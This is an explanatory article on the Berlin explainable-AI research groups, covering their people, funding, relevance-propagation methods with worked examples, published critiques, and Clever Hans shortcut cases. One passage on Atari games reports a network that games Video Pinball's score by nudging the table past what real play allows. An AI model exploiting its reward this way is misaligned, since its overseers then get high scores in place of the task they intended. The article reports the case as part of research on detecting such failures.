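# Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller and the Berlin explainable AI groups

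## Who leads the Berlin groups and who funds them

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods that show why a trained machine learning model gives its outputs. Much of the early work came from Berlin, where three linked institutions now do XAI research: the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) and the AI department of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek are their best-known XAI researchers. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, the two led the team that in 2015 developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for tracing a network's output back to its input.

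Explainable AI exists because neural networks learn from examples rather than follow rules that a programmer wrote. In conventional software, anyone who wonders about an output can look up the code behind it. A neural network consists of neurons, small units of calculation that each multiply their incoming numbers by adjustable weights, add up the products and pass a result to the next layer. Training gradually shifts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting network can sort photographs or finish sentences, but its developers did not choose the reasons for its outputs and have no written record of them. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and billions of adjustable parameters, and the functions of individual neurons remain largely unclear.

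The Berlin groups mostly work on post-hoc explanations, which are computed from a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. A typical post-hoc method takes the score that a network gives to one answer and divides it among the parts of the input. The share credited to a pixel, word or neuron is its relevance, and a heatmap is a picture of the relevance of every pixel or word. Samek's profile page, Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek*, has a photograph that a network classified as "rooster", where the relevance sits on the bird's red comb and wattle, which a zoologist would accept as a reason for the answer. If the relevance had been on a fence in the background, the network would have been much less trustworthy even though its answer was correct. The Berlin researchers found a similar problem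 in a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark.

### The four researchers

Müller is the senior figure. He studied physics in Karlsruhe, took his doctorate in computer science there in 1992, and from 1995 to 2008 ran a data analysis group at GMD FIRST, a Berlin research centre that joined Fraunhofer in 2001. He has held the machine learning chair at TU Berlin since 2006, according to BIFOLD's profile, *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*. He also co-directs BIFOLD with Volker Markl, a TU Berlin professor who works on data management. A conference biography, Falling Walls' *Klaus-Robert Müller*, dates his co-directorship from 2021, while Bernstein Network's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize awarded to Klaus-Robert Müller* (2025) dates it from 1 July 2022. BIFOLD's permanent funding began on the later date, and BIFOLD was already calling him co-director in news items from 2021, so the two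 dates probably describe the same job before and after the institute became permanent.

According to Google Research's *Klaus-Robert Müller*, Müller spent sabbaticals as a Principal Scientist at Google Brain in 2020/21 and at Google DeepMind in 2024/25. Falling Walls adds that he led a team there. In 2025 he and other BIFOLD researchers published two pieces of work with DeepMind researchers: a method for bringing the visual categories of image models closer to human ones, and a model for simulating large molecules. His close ties to Google are relevant because his group scrutinizes AI models and Google builds them, though neither project assessed a Google product.

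In December 2025 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of basic research, named Müller as one of ten winners of the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize 2026. It presented the prize, worth 2.5 million euros, on 18 March 2026. XAI is only one of the reasons for the award. The citation, DFG's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, covers his work in the 1990s with Vladimir Vapnik on support vector machines, a mathematical method for sorting objects into categories, as well as his work on deep neural networks and, more recently, the foundations of XAI. It also covers machine learning in physics and chemistry, which he used to predict solutions of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. In an interview, BIFOLD's *Fundamental research shaping modern AI* (2026), he said he planned to spend part of the money on connecting his group's quantum chemistry models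 with real experiments, and that he also wanted to combine tissue images with protein and radiological data. He has not earmarked the money for XAI. In the same interview he warned that young scientists still have to learn the mathematical foundations of their field to be able to judge whether AI-generated results are correct.

Samek studied computer science at Humboldt University from 2004 to 2010, with periods at Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, was a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 2014. At HHI he first led a machine learning group. When the institute created a separate AI department, it put him in charge, and he told BIFOLD that the department's mission was to make AI "truly trustable and in all aspects practicable". TU Berlin appointed him Professor of Machine Learning and Communications from 1 May 2022, which he discussed in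 the BIFOLD interview *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*. He still holds both jobs, though his profile describes him as joint head of the department. He is also a BIFOLD Fellow, which makes him the main personal link between the three institutions. He also works on compressing neural networks to run on small devices and belongs to the expert group behind an international standard for such compression.

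In March 2026, Fraunhofer HHI listed Sebastian Lapuschkin and Samek as the heads of its Explainable AI group, with a staff of 26 under them. Lapuschkin already led the group in 2023, when idw, a German science news service, quoted him on concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP. He used to publish under the name Bach, and his publication list at Fraunhofer HHI switches from "Bach S" to "Lapuschkin S" in 2016. The first author of the original LRP paper, usually cited as "Bach et al. 2015", is therefore also the first author of the 2019 paper on Clever Hans models.

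Grégoire Montavon is a co-author of the LRP paper, as are Müller and Samek. Montavon took a master's degree in Lausanne in 2009 and a doctorate at TU Berlin in 2013, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, and was first author of a 2017 paper that gave relevance methods a mathematical grounding. After a guest professorship at the Free University of Berlin from 2022 to 2025, listed in FU Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, Montavon took up a joint professorship at BIFOLD and the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, on 1 April 2025. Montavon's new group, Explainable Machine Learning in Medicine, is attached to the hospital's heart centre. BIFOLD announced at the time that one of the group's first projects would look for clinical variables that predict how heart patients fare, and that its basic research would continue with the TU Berlin group and HHI.

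### A chair, a national centre and an applied institute

The three institutions do different jobs. Like other university chairs, Müller's teaches, supervises doctoral students and applies for grants. Its largest contribution may be the researchers it has trained. According to the Bernstein Network, 48 former members of the group have become professors.

BIFOLD is a research centre with guaranteed public funding. It was formed around 2020 by merging two centres at TU Berlin, one for big data (funded from 2014) and one for machine learning (funded from 2018). It is based at TU Berlin, with the Charité as partner, and describes itself as one of six national AI centres, with 14 research groups. Many of those groups have little to do with XAI, because the institute covers data management as well as machine learning.

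HHI belongs to the Fraunhofer society, which does applied research and passes the results to industry. According to a company profile on the trade fair site Agritechnica, the whole society has nearly 32,000 employees in 75 institutes and units, and an annual budget of 3.6 billion euros, of which 3.1 billion comes from contract research, paid for project by project by outside clients and funders. A department funded this way takes on varied work. Fraunhofer HHI's *Projects* lists work ranging from satellite data on air quality to lorry parking and, since October 2025, an explainable document-search system for lawyers. It also lists BIFOLD, from January 2020, and both of its predecessors, so the national centre and the applied institute have been connected through projects as well as through Samek.

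### German public money

Between 2019 and 2022, BIFOLD relied on project grants, with over 32 million euros from the federal budget, according to Bernstein Network, while the State of Berlin promised eight new AI professorships. Since 1 July 2022 it has received 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from Berlin. It is one of five centres that share 100 million euros a year under the same federal-state agreement, and its funding is at the top of the range. These figures come from a joint press release, BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research "Made In Berlin"*. The average federal contribution rose from about 8 million to 11 million euros a year, but the bigger change is that the funding no longer ends with a project. This matters for XAI because a method can take years to go from a first paper to a test that anyone outside the group trusts. The 22 million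 euros funds the whole institute, so the budget for XAI is much smaller.

A separate federal grant supports the project REFRAME. The DFG funds research through competitive grants. Samek is a principal investigator in its research unit DeSBi, which combines deep learning and statistics for biomedical data. Müller's record in the DFG's database, *Professor Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, lists completed grants on kernel methods (the family that includes support vector machines), chemistry, brain-computer interfaces and concepts of learning in deep networks. As of December 2024, it also listed him as a participant in MATH+, a large Berlin mathematics cluster. HHI had its own MATH+ project from 2019 to 2021, on measuring how uncertain an explanation is.

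### European projects

The European Union funds much of the applied work through consortia of many partners. A project's total budget covers every partner, so Berlin receives only part of it. Fraunhofer signs its EU contracts as a single legal entity based in Munich, so the amount listed for "Fraunhofer" in a project's accounts may not all have gone to HHI.

iToBoS, short for Intelligent Total Body Scanner, ran from April 2021 to March 2025 under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Its purpose was the early detection of melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors can usually cure if they find it soon enough. Dermatologists normally check moles one by one with a hand-held instrument. The project's scanner, built by Bosch, covers the whole body in six minutes, and doctors then see a risk assessment for each mole. HHI contributed AI models and XAI methods, as described in Fraunhofer's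 *AI diagnostic platform improves early detection of skin cancer*. The total budget was 12.04 million euros. The University of Girona coordinated the project, and the page of its robotics and vision institute, ViCOROB's *iToBoS*, puts the university's own budget at 1.14 million, so even the coordinator had less than a tenth of the whole.

The grant for this medical device project also paid for a good part of the Berlin groups' general work on XAI, which had no direct connection with skin. The publications listed in Fraunhofer HHI's *Intelligent Total Body Scanner* include a paper on finding and removing Clever Hans behaviour, a test set for checking explanations against known answers, and Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations.

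TEMA (Trusted Extremely Precise Mapping and Prediction for Emergency Management) belongs to Horizon Europe, the successor programme, and was due to run from December 2022 to November 2026. It builds systems that combine different kinds of data during floods and wildfires, draw maps, predict how the disaster will develop and recommend responses in real time, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Trusted Extremely Precise Mapping and Prediction for Emergency Management*. UCP Knowledge Network's *TEMA* puts the EU's contribution at 11.34 million euros, and Fraunhofer HHI's *Launch of EU project TEMA* (2023) reports 20 partner institutions. In the proposal, the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki and the German Aerospace Center each asked for about 1.38 million euros, or 12%, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation Summary Report*.

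ACHILLES, also a Horizon Europe project, deals with AI development itself and runs from November 2024 to October 2028. Its 16 organisations from ten countries share a little over 8 million euros, according to Portugal Global's *Porto leads 8 million European project*. Fraunhofer Portugal, a sister organisation in Porto, coordinates the project, and the German Fraunhofer society is a separate partner. The main product will be a software workbench that helps developers meet legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. Innovation News Network's *The ACHILLES project* describes a development cycle that starts with users' needs and ends with explanations, estimates of the model's uncertainty and continuous monitoring. The partners plan to try it on glaucoma screening, identity checks, script writing and pharmaceutical compliance. Of the EU projects here, ACHILLES is the closest to HHI's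 interest in auditing AI, which also motivates SemanticLens, the institute's method for searching the inside of a network.

TEF-Health, a testing and experimentation facility for AI and robotics in health care, runs from January 2023 to December 2027. It is meant to give developers of medical AI a place to test their products.

### Commercial interests

The groups, or people close to them, also have commercial interests. According to the Bernstein Network, Müller's group has produced more than 20 start-ups with over 500 jobs in Berlin. Müller has also worked with large chemical companies for many years. The business directory The Org lists him as co-founder and lead technical adviser of Aignostics, an AI pathology company. Aignostics was a partner in a BIFOLD study of lung cancer prognosis in November 2025, so Müller, a director of that public institute, had a stake in the company it was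 working with.

HHI set up its AI department to move XAI and network compression into industry. Fraunhofer and TU Berlin have sought patent protection for relevance scoring in neural networks, and HHI has a start-up programme. Samek told Fraunhofer HHI (2024) that AI start-ups will succeed only if their models' decisions are transparent. He may well be right, but HHI has a commercial interest in that view, and the same article describes HHI as a "global leader" in the field it is promoting. This interest doesn't count against the methods, which other researchers can test for themselves, but it is a reason to give those tests more weight than the institutions' press releases.

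## Relevance: how the Berlin methods explain a decision

The relevance of a pixel or neuron is its share of the score for one answer. Relevance is positive when it counts as evidence for the answer and negative when it counts as evidence against it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to divide the score so that the shares of all the pixels add up to it.

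Their method, LRP, works backwards from the answer. The network first runs as usual, and the program keeps the activation (the output) of every neuron. The neuron for the chosen answer starts with relevance equal to its score. It passes this relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Those neurons do the same, and so on down to the pixels. In symbols, a neuron i with activation xᵢ contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ to a neuron j above it, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. If zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j, then i receives from j

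Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it.

The fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to one, so each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, and the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues compare it to the law that as much electric current flows out of a junction as flows in. In real networks conservation holds only approximately, because most neurons also add a constant, called a bias, and the relevance it takes is not assigned to any input.

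### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and two hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 1
- output = h1 + 2·h2 = 5

The output neuron has a relevance of 5. It received 3 from h1 and 2 from h2, so those are their relevances. The inputs x1 and x2 contributed 1 and 2 to h1, so h1's relevance of 3 is divided into (1, 2). They contributed 2 and −1 to h2, which sum to 1, so dividing h2's relevance of 2 in those proportions gives (4, −2). Adding these shares gives x1 a relevance of 5 and x2 a relevance of 0, so the method attributes the whole output to x1.

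A direct test is to set each input to zero in turn and run the network again. Without x1, the output falls from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. Without x2, it stays at 5. The result, (3, 0), matches LRP for x2 but not for x1 because of the ReLU in h2. Removing x1 lowers the sum inside h2 to −1, but the ReLU stops at zero, so the output loses only 2 through h2 rather than the 4 that LRP assigned.

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the score. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and gave an example of a bad rule that does. It divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, so evidence against the answer counts as evidence for it. In the small network, this rule even gives x2 more relevance than x1. The table also includes Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding an input over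 every order in which the inputs could be added.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Positive contributions only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Absolute size of contributions | 2.33 | 2.67 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Setting each input to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 |

(The epsilon row applies ε only between the inputs and the hidden neurons.)

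### What epsilon and gamma change

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 2 and −1.99, their sum is 0.01, and the rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 200 for one input and by −199 for the other. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the sum in the denominator (or subtracting it if the sum is negative). Some relevance is lost, mostly from neurons whose contributions are weak or partly cancel. In the small network with ε = 1, h1 loses a quarter of its relevance and h2, whose contributions partly cancel, loses half. This ε is far too large for real use, but it makes the loss easy to see.

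In deep networks, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as an input changes) can vary wildly between almost identical images, which makes the basic rule's heatmaps noisy. The gamma rule produces smoother heatmaps by multiplying every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, which gives supporting evidence more influence. As γ grows, the result approaches that of the rule that counts only positive contributions. In the small network, the relevance moves from (5, 0) at γ = 0 towards (3, 2).

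Both rules also have a mathematical justification, deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. A Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function by a straight line near some reference point. A single expansion of a whole network works badly because good reference points are hard to find, so the method expands each neuron separately, which is much easier. Different reference points lead to different LRP rules. The basic rule corresponds to a point where all activations are near zero, far from the real data, and the epsilon rule corresponds to a point closer to the data.

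The user still has to choose which rule to apply to each layer. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for the very top layers, epsilon for the upper layers, and gamma or a similar rule for the convolutional layers below, which detect local patterns in an image. In the 2020 review, Samek and colleagues applied epsilon throughout a network that estimated people's ages. The heatmaps were too cluttered to read, and they advised users to try different settings. This advice is practical, but a user who follows it may keep the heatmap that looks most sensible, even if the network isn't making its decisions sensibly.

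### Concept relevance propagation

In the small network, x2 gets zero relevance because its two effects on the output cancel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation (CRP) to separate such effects in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022; journal version 2023). CRP runs the same backward pass as LRP, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every component to zero except the ones under study. In an image network, a component is usually a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. In the small network, keeping only h1 gives the inputs relevances of (1, 2), and keeping only h2 gives (4, −2). So x2 raises the output through h1 and lowers it by the same amount through h2. Setting x2 to zero confirms this, since h1 then contributes 2 less to the output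 and h2 contributes 2 more.

A heatmap for one channel shows where the channel mattered, but not what pattern it detects. Researchers usually identify the pattern by collecting the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead rank images by how much relevance the channel receives when the network predicts a given class, then crop and mask the top images to show only the relevant part. The two rankings can differ because a channel may respond strongly to something that later layers don't use. In one network, the most activating images suggested that certain channels detected white strokes, but the most relevant images showed that the network mainly used these channels to detect white strokes in written characters.

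People still have to name the concept, and Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" reflect their own reading of the examples. When they analyzed a photograph of a northern flicker, a speckled woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head. CRP separated the channels for black eyes and a red spot on the head from those for dots on the body, and showed that the dotted texture contributed most.

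In another experiment, Achtibat and colleagues tested VGG-16, a standard image classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet, on a watermarked photograph of a safe. They switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. The researchers then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels, number 361, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could damage correct predictions.

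CRP can also distinguish channels that look redundant when judged by their activations alone. Four channels in a related network all responded to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either, but a lot for typewriter keyboards.

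These explanations are easier to interpret if each channel represents one concept, an assumption Achtibat and colleagues treat as a simplification. When several channels encode a concept together, a heatmap for one channel shows only part of that concept.

They also tested whether CRP helps people judge what influenced a network. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and judged whether the border had influenced the network. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different explanation method. With CRP and its example images, participants spotted the border's influence in 89.1% of cases where it was real and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of cases where it wasn't. The next best method, Grad-CAM,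 which produces coarse heatmaps, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated Gradients, a method based on averaged gradients, did about as well as guessing, at 53.7% and 49.7%.

Its users were still the most confident, at about 77%, just ahead of the CRP group at 76%. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five. How convincing an explanation feels is evidently a poor guide to whether it helps.

The study supports CRP for a narrow task. Participants knew which flaw to look for, whereas a real inspector often doesn't. The CRP group also saw example images that the other groups lacked, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps or the examples helped. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would be statistically significant. That is good practice if they calculated the number beforehand, but if they chose it after seeing results, the evidence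 is weaker than it appears.

### Why transformers needed new rules

LRP was developed for image networks, which multiply changing inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also multiply changing quantities by each other. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, its attention mechanism calculates how much to draw on every other token, then adds up information from them in those proportions. Both the proportions and the information depend on the text, and the basic LRP rule has no way to divide credit between them. A softmax function calculates the proportions by turning raw scores into shares that add up to one. Even if every raw score is zero, N tokens each get a share of 1/N, so part of the result doesn't come from any input.

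Müller and Montavon helped write *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which proposed an early solution. It identified attention and layer normalisation (a step that rescales activations) as the main causes of unreliable explanations, and treated the attention proportions as constants so that no relevance flows through the softmax. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early code left out the rules for the blocks between attention layers, so older comparisons may have tested an incomplete version of LRP.

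*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the attention proportions. Where the network multiplies two changing quantities, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. For the softmax it uses a Taylor expansion: a raw score xᵢ receives xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · R), where sᵢ is the share that the softmax calculated, Rᵢ is the relevance of that share, and R is the total relevance of all the shares. Some relevance goes to a hidden bias, because the softmax gives each of N scores a share of 1/N even when all the scores are zero. Earlier rules strictly conserved relevance at this step, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that this put most of them at risk of severe numerical instability.

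AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass and also gives the relevance of neurons inside the model. The researchers used these relevance scores to change a language model's answer. Given the start of a sentence about where ice bears live, the model continued with "Arctic". Switching off a neuron associated with cold and activating one associated with dry climates changed the continuation to "Desert", while activating one associated with sweets produced "Candy Store". This is a single example, but the intervention is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows that the neurons affect the output.

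### Outside corrections and uses

A transformer needs to know the order of the tokens, so it combines each token with information about its position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues in Tel Aviv (2025) pointed out that existing LRP methods gave this positional information no relevance. In models that add it to the tokens at the start, this omission violates conservation. The group treated each token and its position as a pair of inputs, each with its own share of relevance, and reported clearly better results than AttnLRP on text and images. In some cases, the relevance of positions alone beat standard methods. But their final step keeps only positive relevance, so the finished heatmap does not add up to the output.

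Another problem was that AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each model type. By late 2025 it covered only a handful, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and BERT. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and multiplication, that make up all these models. Deep learning software keeps only the numbers it needs for gradients, so it keeps neither term of an addition, but LRP needs both. Their program therefore postpones dividing the relevance until it can reconstruct the missing numbers further down the network.

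The Waterloo researchers' rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures. In a deletion test on VGG-16, their method scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for a specialised version of LRP. For addition, though, they suggest splitting relevance by absolute size, the same kind of split that Bach and colleagues had given as a cautionary example in 2015.

Researchers have also used LRP for tasks far from its original purpose. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (January 2026) applied a version of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many predictions, in place of the average squared gradient, which takes more computation. This use requires only a rough measure of which inputs matter, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the relevance or on conservation.

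### Does relevance follow what the network does?

Samek and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. In the small network, the output rises by 5 for each unit of x1 and doesn't change with x2, so multiplying by the inputs gives (5, 0) again. Any deep learning library can compute this product without LRP. Anything LRP adds in such networks must therefore come from epsilon, gamma and the other variants, which need their own evidence.

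Some of the evidence comes from deletion tests. A program removes the pixels with the highest relevance first, fills the gaps with plausible colours and records how fast the network's score falls. In the 2020 review, LRP did far better than random removal, and better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, a network with a less regular structure. Integrated Gradients made the score fall faster at first. But when the program had removed 10% of a picture of a dog this way, the score had mostly gone while the dog looked almost untouched. So the method had found pixels to which the network was oversensitive rather than the whole pattern it used. LRP was also fast, producing 204 explanations a second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for covering up parts of the image in turn.

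Smooth heatmaps may not reflect what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot be showing what the replaced layers had learned. Guided backpropagation, which favours positive evidence much as some LRP rules do, failed the check. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf extended the criticism to LRP in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) and gave a mathematical reason. Under a rule that counts only positive contributions, each layer mixes the relevance from the layer above without any negative terms. After many layers, the pattern that reaches the pixels is nearly the same wherever the relevance started. Heatmaps for two different answers can then look alike even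 when the network used different evidence for each.

In 2023, Alexander Binder, Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller, Samek and others replied with a paper on the shortcomings of these checks. They showed that meaningless noise can pass them easily, because it changes whenever the network does. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below intact, and that strongly active channels will probably still have a large effect on the output. Even a faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its shape after this randomisation.

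The reply is a convincing argument against using the check to rank methods, but it doesn't remove the mathematical problem that Sixt and colleagues found. That problem is strongest when many consecutive layers count only positive contributions. A moderate gamma keeps some of the negative evidence, so it should reduce the problem, but it makes the picture noisier.

The newest challenge, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), compares LRP with the test of removing one input at a time. It begins with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP's equal split gives them relevances of (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies the last two first, the result is (12, 6, 6), so the explanation depends on the order of the steps even though the function is the same. The paper then tests two simple attention networks that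 compute the same function in different orders. Their AttnLRP explanations have a correlation of only 0.79, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

They then tested BERT, an older language model, on two sets of film reviews. On the short reviews, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22, while the 2022 method that bypasses the softmax reached 0.52. On the longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. You et al. conclude that sending relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers.

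Disagreement with leave-one-out is not always a fault, however. Removing any one of the three numbers from the product lowers the result by 24, so leave-one-out gives a total of 72 for an output of 24. It also misses words that can stand in for each other, since removing just one changes little. In the same experiments, removing words cumulatively, most relevant first, lowered BERT's score further with AttnLRP's ranking than with the leave-one-out ranking, on both sets of reviews. AttnLRP's relevances therefore can't be arbitrary, even though they depend on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues offer no finished remedy, but they suggest treating a larger part of the attention mechanism as a single unit, so that the order of the steps inside it would matter less.

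## Clever Hans: right answers for the wrong reasons

A faithful heatmap can reveal that a model reached the right answer from the wrong evidence. The Berlin groups call this the Clever Hans effect, a name they borrowed from psychology. Clever Hans was a horse that became a sensation in Germany in the early 1900s because he seemed to do sums, getting about 90% of them right. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression. When Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, he couldn't answer. A Clever Hans model scores well on test data by using a feature that has nothing to do with the task.

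Clever Hans behaviour is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of its training examples, so it does worse when tested on new ones. A Clever Hans model usually passes that test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that developers tend to take the test data from the same collection as the training data, so both contain the same misleading feature.

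The Clever Hans effect is also different from bias against a group of people, although one can cause the other. A model that recognises horses by a watermark does not disadvantage any group. But when Lorenz Linhardt, Müller and Montavon trained a network to find blond people in celebrity portraits, it treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair and overlooked many blond men.

### The horse watermark

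In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of a picture and passes the summary to a support vector machine. The other was a deep neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it, was 80.5% for the older model and 81.6% for the network.

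LRP heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older model relied mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online archive, and apparently nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection as a benchmark.

The researchers then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer detected the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. These edits confirmed, without relying on LRP, what the heatmaps had suggested.

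The comparison doesn't show that deep networks avoid such errors. This one had an advantage, since ImageNet contains zebras and several other categories that overlap with PASCAL's. The older model also describes each region of a picture separately, so it can easily learn a mark that is always in the same corner. And the deep network had learned to treat padding as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps by repeating the pixels at the border, which in aeroplane pictures produced mostly plain blue sky.

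### Water behind a ship

Boats are a harder case because water does predict them. The older model recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and some boats received negative relevance because they hid part of the water. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", with strong evidence against a boat. In the network, the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for a boat.

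The Berlin researchers count using water to recognise ships as Clever Hans behaviour, but it fits the definition less well than the watermark does. Ships are usually on water, and people also use the surroundings to recognise things. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that such models "will certainly fail" in the real world, where boats may sit on trailers. That is too strong, because the model would fail on those boats but do well on most others. Whether water is a legitimate clue depends on what the model is for. A program that sorts holiday photographs can use it, though it wouldn't help to count ships in dry dock.

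Removing such clues can also make a model worse on some images. When Linhardt and his co-authors made their blond-hair model rely less on features other than hair, it found more blond people among men and people wearing neckties, but fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair was hard to see.

### Two Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that had learned to play Atari games, where an unexpected strategy may be a good one. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The researchers saved the network at 200 stages in each of six training runs and measured the relevance of each object on the screen. Relevance rose first for the ball, then for the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 stages for the edges of the wall, where the network had begun to dig tunnels. A ball that goes through a tunnel bounces around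 behind the wall and scores many points. Good human players also dig tunnels, so the network had found a useful strategy on its own.

In Video Pinball, the network did not use the flippers. It nudged the table to send the ball through one switch four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved the ball to another switch where it could score indefinitely. A real pinball machine would soon have registered a tilt and ended play on that ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the network was doing what its training rewarded. The mistake was choosing score as the goal, whereas the horse classifier had the right goal but misleading data.

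### SpRAy: sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can inspect a heatmap for every picture in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in one class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, in this case 20 × 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
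4. Find groups of heatmaps with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
5. Look at the unusual groups and decide whether the model's evidence is acceptable.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each has. If the heatmaps fall into four completely separate groups, L has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

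For the older model's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in landscape pictures, and show-jumping hurdles. Sorting the photographs themselves did not separate the tags. SpRAy also revealed the aeroplane padding, which the researchers had missed when checking heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

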